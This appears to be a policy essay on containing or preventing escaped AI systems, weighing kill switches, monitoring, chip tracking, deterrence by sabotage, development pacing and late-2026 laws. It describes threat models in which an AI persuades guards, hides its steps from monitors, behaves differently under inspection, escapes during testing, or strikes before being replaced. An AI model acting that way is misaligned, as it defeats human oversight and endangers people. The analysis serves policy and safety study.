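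Food may be the most useful preparation. Governments that had stored food and medicine and could run water systems without the internet would lose far fewer people in a shutdown, which lowers $C$ in the inequality above and would make leaders more willing to act early. These preparations would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a solar storm, so they are worth making even if no AI ever escapes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to build resilience to advanced AI however it develops.

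Governments could also protect the targets an AI would need to attack. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, argue that even a superintelligence would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. It couldn't guess a long random key, for example. Defenders could close off the attacks that are certain to work, so that the AI had to rely on uncertain ones, especially persuading people. If operating a dangerous system required three people's agreement, and the AI had an independent 10% chance of persuading each one, it would succeed 0.1% of the time.

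*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* replies that ordinary humans have already beaten many of the suggested safeguards. Stuxnet reached machines that had no internet connection, and people can be tricked into revealing keys that no computer could guess. The paper also doubts that anyone could place extra guards around every weapon, water system and power station in time. If an AI could try 1,000 sites, with a 0.1% chance of getting into each, it would have about a 63% chance of getting into at least one. But a failed attempt to persuade a guard might expose it. The paper still supports the work, partly because it would protect people from anyone's AI, including one that criminals had downloaded and modified.

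### Whether partial measures buy time

None of these defences would reliably stop a superintelligence that had prepared for them, but they could still be useful because the first AI to get loose may not be a superintelligence. *Non technical strategies for confronting a human level AI* argues that an AI of roughly human ability might escape because it couldn't be sure of building a successor that shared its goals. A kill switch could work against such an AI even if a superintelligence would evade it.

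Even against a stronger AI, a delay can decide the outcome. In the earlier example, people needed 21 months to cut off an AI that became self-sufficient in 18, so setting the AI back by four months would let them cut it off in time. Gruetzemacher suggests that preparations might also deter an AI that was unsure of winning. But they could prompt an AI to act if it expected its developer to replace it soon, since it would have little to gain by waiting.

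Delaying a loose superintelligence for several months would require restrictions that people can live with for that long. Few countries could go without the internet or electricity for months, and an AI that knew this could wait for the restrictions to end. Chip permits, closer checks on who rents computing power and separate networks for power stations would have less effect at any one time, but governments could keep them in place for years.

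## What each answer implies for containment and prevention

Governments that kept such measures in place for years would probably face more than one escape, and a response that works almost every time can still fail in the long run. Suppose $n$ AIs escape one after another, and people fail to contain each one with the same independent probability $f$. The chance that they contain all of them is

$$P = (1-f)^n$$

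| Escapes | Chance of containing each one | Chance of containing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 50 | 99% | 61% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 61% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 78% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% |

Prevention lowers $n$, the number of escapes, and better containment lowers $f$, the chance that containment fails in each one. Starting from 100 escapes and a 1% failure rate, halving either one raises $P$, the chance that every escape is contained, from 37% to about 61%. Raising the containment rate from 99% to 99.5% therefore protects people about as well as preventing 50 escapes, so a government that cared only about $P$ would pay for whichever was cheaper. The 100 escapes are only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that escapes are independent. Real ones wouldn't be, since companies with the same habits would make the same mistakes.

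### What people can learn from a failure

If an uncontained AI did about as much harm as one bomb, people would recover and learn from it. If the share of escapes that caused disasters stayed at 1%, a thousand escapes would cause ten disasters on average. If people learned enough from each disaster to halve that rate, there would be about three.

If the harm had no limit, nobody would be left to learn from the first failure, which is Yudkowsky's point about the first critical try. People could still learn from the escapes they contained. Suppose the failure rate started at 1% and fell by a twentieth after each contained escape. The chance of never failing would be about 82%, however many escapes followed. But later AIs would probably be harder to contain. If the rate instead rose by a fiftieth each time, it would reach 7% by the hundredth escape, and the chance of containing all 100 would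 be only 4%. MIRI expects a more abrupt change, with containment becoming nearly impossible once an AI can defeat humanity.

The limit on harm also affects how much effort preventing an escape justifies. With a 1% failure rate and 140,000 deaths per failure, each escape kills 1,400 people on average. If a failure kills all 8.2 billion people, the average rises to 82 million, so preventing an escape saves nearly 60,000 times as many lives. Better containment becomes more valuable in the same proportion, so enormous stakes alone don't favour prevention over containment. The case for putting prevention first depends on the failure rate $f$ being high and hard to reduce. If people could contain a superintelligence only one time in ten, halving the failure rate would still leave a 45% chance of disaster from a single escape.

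### Alarms and locks

Airlines have been able to learn from accidents because each one does limited harm. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak writes that commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but that it took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold, or one halving every seven and a half years. He doesn't think AI developers have 50 years, and he expects AI to go wrong in far more ways than an aeroplane can.

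Barak prioritizes detection over prevention. By prevention he means getting a model to refuse dangerous requests, which is narrower than keeping an AI from escaping. His former colleague Butler Lampson used to say that alarms, not locks, protect houses from burglary. Barak's main example is someone who wants AI help to build a weapon of mass destruction. A refusal won't stop that person, who can look for help elsewhere. Many biology questions are also usually innocent, and a model often can't determine why someone is asking.

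Repeated attempts make it more likely that an attacker will get past a model's refusals, but also that a monitor will notice the attacker. If the chances are independent, a model that refuses 98% of dangerous requests will answer at least one of 100 about 87% of the time. A monitor that notices only 2% of those requests has the same chance of catching at least one. Companies can flag requests more freely than they can refuse them, because a false alarm takes up an investigator's time but doesn't make the product worse.

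A misaligned AI trying to escape would have the same problem, since it would have to hide every step. But an alarm helps only if somebody responds in time. In June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to its source and let the test continue. Once an AI is running on machines its developer can't reach, the developer can't monitor it at all.

Barak agrees that prevention is essential. He wants companies to reserve a fixed and sufficiently large share of their compute for safety research, monitoring and repair, and he thinks watching a model may take more compute than running it. Reserving this compute would help most against a group hiding inside an AI company, the scenario Cotra fears, and least against open models on home computers. He also worries that governments could use monitoring to control people. He suggests AI that runs on people's own devices as one remedy, but companies would find those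 models hardest to monitor.

Resilience is a natural policy if the harm is bounded, since a society that recovers quickly loses less in each failure, but it takes a long time to build. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew about its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Friendly AIs that found every software flaw would help little if companies had no reliable way to send out the fixes.

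Anthropic proposed a law in June 2026 that would make developers report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That is soon enough for other companies to learn from an incident that has ended, but far too late to help contain an AI that doubled its number of copies every 2 days. After 15 days, it would have about 180 copies for each one it started with.

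### A climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. AI safety measures might similarly prevent small failures, so that AI is much more powerful when the first serious one happens. The philosophers count a failure as serious if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.

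The argument rests on four assumptions:

- A serious failure is certain to happen sooner or later.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be at the first failure, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the power that AI can be expected to have by then.
- People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

The paper's argument isn't against safety measures in general. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make it more dangerous later. According to the paper, the argument doesn't seem to apply to nuclear safety either, unless one accident could trigger others, a question the paper leaves open.

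The argument depends a lot on whether harm has a maximum. Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people if it happened today, and that the number doubles with each year of progress. A measure that postponed the failure by seven years would raise the toll to 1.28 million. If no failure could kill more than 140,000 people, the toll would stop rising after less than four years of delay.

Cappelen and colleagues note in a footnote that if harm has a maximum, the argument applies only below the point where AI could reach it, just as a climber who is already high enough to die from a fall loses nothing by going higher. They aren't sure the harm from AI has a maximum, because AI might do something worse than killing everyone, such as torturing people forever. MIRI's argument concerns extinction, which is a maximum in this sense. Once an AI could kill everyone, a measure that held it back for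 ten years would give people ten more years to live.

One reply is that safety might improve faster than danger grows. The paper answers that safety always depends on fallible people, and that near-perfection gets harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage needs no such precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, one bad period could be enough for a disaster. Aviation is a counterexample to any general rule that danger outpaces safety, since planes became much bigger while flying became much safer. But a plane crash can kill only so many people, so aviation is weaker evidence about a technology whose harm might have no limit.

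The argument's weakest part is its focus on the first failure. The paper imagines a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Preventing the village attack means the first attack to happen is bigger, but it still saves 2,000 lives. The paper accepts this, but replies that a small AI disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a larger one. The argument therefore works only if people change course after a small failure. In the climbing story the fall ends the climb, but companies would probably keep developing AI after a disaster that killed 10,000 people, unless governments stopped them.

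The paper presents this argument as a puzzle because it seems sound but its conclusion is hard to believe. According to the paper, anyone who accepts the argument might support bans on some AI research, restrictions on hardware or less work on certain kinds of safety.

### Halting development

MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence development. While a halt held, there would be no escaped superintelligence to contain, so the failure rate wouldn't matter. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

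Supporters of a halt think that regulating the release of models is not enough. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in June 2026 that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide. The attack on Hugging Face a month later supports his argument, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

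The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by one country, not to a worldwide pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite worldwide pause. He also says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or would realise in time that it couldn't. Supporters of such a pause would still have to show that they could catch a country that cheated.

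How much weight the benefits should get depends on how bad a failure would be. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Cancer alone kills roughly 10 million people a year, so delaying a cure by one year could lead to as many deaths as 70 Hiroshima bombs. If an escaped AI could do no more harm than one bomb, a halt would be very hard to justify. If it could kill everyone, a one-year halt that led to 10 million deaths would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points, even counting only people alive now.

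### Testing and pacing

Amodei's own proposals fall between learning from failures and halting. He thought the takeover of the internet that he warned about in September could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In his view, the harm from an escape is limited today, but the limit will keep rising if companies make AI more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if badly designed or used. He wants independent testers to examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He says stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble "weaponizable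 nuclear materials" and threatens humanity as a whole rather than a limited number of people.

Unlike an aeroplane, a misaligned AI might behave differently when it is being inspected. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei accepts that powerful models may evade tests, and he wants broader evaluations, independent audits and more research into what happens inside models.

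By September Amodei thought testing was no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that companies slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up, and that they give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, access badges and company laptops, and the government might have to exempt the companies' cooperation from antitrust law. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

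In November he suggested that a law might require developers to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. For the first 60 to 90 days, they couldn't use a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. If each model could otherwise help build a better one within three months, this wait would cut the pace from four generations a year to about two. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the mechanism to a reactor's control rods.

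Pacing answers the climbing argument better than most safety measures do. Those measures are like chalk, which helps a climber get higher before she falls. Pacing slows AI development, so a failure at any given date would involve a less powerful AI. But Cappelen and colleagues warn that AI that looks safe may attract more investment, which could speed up progress again. Slower progress also doesn't limit how powerful AI eventually becomes. If companies wasted the extra time, the same disaster would happen later, as Amodei seems to recognise when he says they must use it wisely.

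Critics mainly object that pacing is too weak. Casar thinks slowing development is not enough, and thezvi doubts that the tests and audits would have "teeth". He says companies could tailor their risk reports to satisfy a regulator, and that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with California's law and another for its own use.

In his November plan, Amodei partly answers this by proposing a power to stop companies from training or using models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Strict enough thresholds would amount to a halt until companies could show that the next step was safe, while loose ones would change very little. He doesn't propose specific thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would leave them to a qualified agency.

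Others suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hold back its competitors. UA.News quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who accused the company in 2025 of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while this debate is public and most people already distrust the industry. Tabarrok has a fair point, but Anthropic would still benefit from rules it could follow more easily than a newer company could. The suspicion is a reason to examine each rule closely, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented.

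On the same day as Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different approach, with flexible limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become. Companies could raise these limits as safety methods improved. They would measure capability partly by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes their figures hard to compare, and UA.News notes that the proposal doesn't specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. People would have to agree on these limits and enforce them, whereas a bomb's fuel limits its power.

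### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also stop one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. MAIM is modelled on mutual assured destruction, which deters a nuclear attack by threatening retaliation. Rivals could secretly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre.

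A state would have two reasons to threaten to stop a rival from building superintelligence. A rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone, and one that kept control could dominate everyone else. This strategy doesn't require leaders to agree about what a loose AI would do, since fear of domination could be enough. It is a form of prevention, because states would act before a dangerous AI existed. The threat is aimed at governments and would do nothing to deter an AI that was already loose.

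The authors think states are already close to this situation, and they point to similar temptations in the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, which suggests that leaders rarely carry out such strikes even when they or others consider them.

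This is close to thezvi's main objection in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*. Deterrence works only if every major power takes superintelligence seriously, knows that its rivals do too, and expects them to act. The threshold is also much vaguer than a nuclear test, so leaders could persuade themselves that a rival's project wasn't dangerous yet. North Korea got its bombs because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. So Barak's example of a dangerous state that stronger powers keep in check is also an example of deterrence failing to prevent the danger.

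The same critic doubts that sabotage would delay a project by more than a few months, and fears that missile strikes on data centres could lead to a full-scale war. Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipate some of this, and want states to agree in advance on which steps would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities and let other states see enough of what happens inside them. These measures would reduce the risk of a mistake and the number of deaths from a strike, but they wouldn't make a delay of a few months more useful. Even so, thezvi thinks governments should develop the ability to carry out such a plan in case they need it.

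### Counting chips as inspectors count uranium

Nuclear controls depend on bombs needing rare, heavy material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. They can weigh the material, seal the containers and notice if some is missing. The agency uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb.

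A thief who copies an AI model's weights leaves the originals in place, so no stocktaking would reveal the theft. A very large model compressed to 2.5 terabytes would fit on a portable drive, and the thief could make thousands of copies from it. Once a model is public, no government can collect all the copies.

Chips are a better match for uranium because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and Taiwan is central to their production. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track high-end chips by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using features that report a chip's location. Counting can't protect the weights, so they would rely on better security at AI companies for that.

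The comparison fails in one important way, because the uranium needed for a bomb stays nearly constant while the number of chips needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. Anthropic's proposed law would therefore eventually replace its computing-power thresholds with ones based on what a model can do, according to The Decoder. If freely available models continue to match the best private ones after four to eight months, as AISI estimated, chip controls may delay an ability by less than a year. Governments could also overlook the gaming computers and household devices that small models run on.

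Chip controls are much more useful for prevention than for containment. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide, so inspectors could count the chips. After an escape, the AI might already have moved to unregistered hardware.

These controls also affect whether a slowdown in one country is possible. To address the worry that China would overtake the United States, Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and protecting models better against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The restrictions might preserve an American lead large enough to allow some delay, but China may be less willing to join an agreement if it sees them as an attempt to keep it behind. Any agreement would also have to deal with cheating, which would be easier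 to detect if chips were counted.

### Laws and promises in December 2026

American law so far mostly requires disclosure. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that Amodei describes as transparency legislation, meant to make companies disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. The September White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and, according to Amodei, supports outside evaluators at AI companies. The United States has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

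Chip controls may become law sooner than limits on AI development. Amodei supports three bills on exports, including one that would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, lawmakers are negotiating whether to add them to a defence bill that must pass before the end of 2026. His wider principles are only an outline. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it. The Business Times thinks Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely.

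Until Congress acts, companies decide for themselves how far to slow down. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is moving more than 100 extra staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and smaller-scale research has continued during the delay.

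Anthropic has also started working with outside evaluators. thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for giving evaluators some access, but says the evaluators don't yet have the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.
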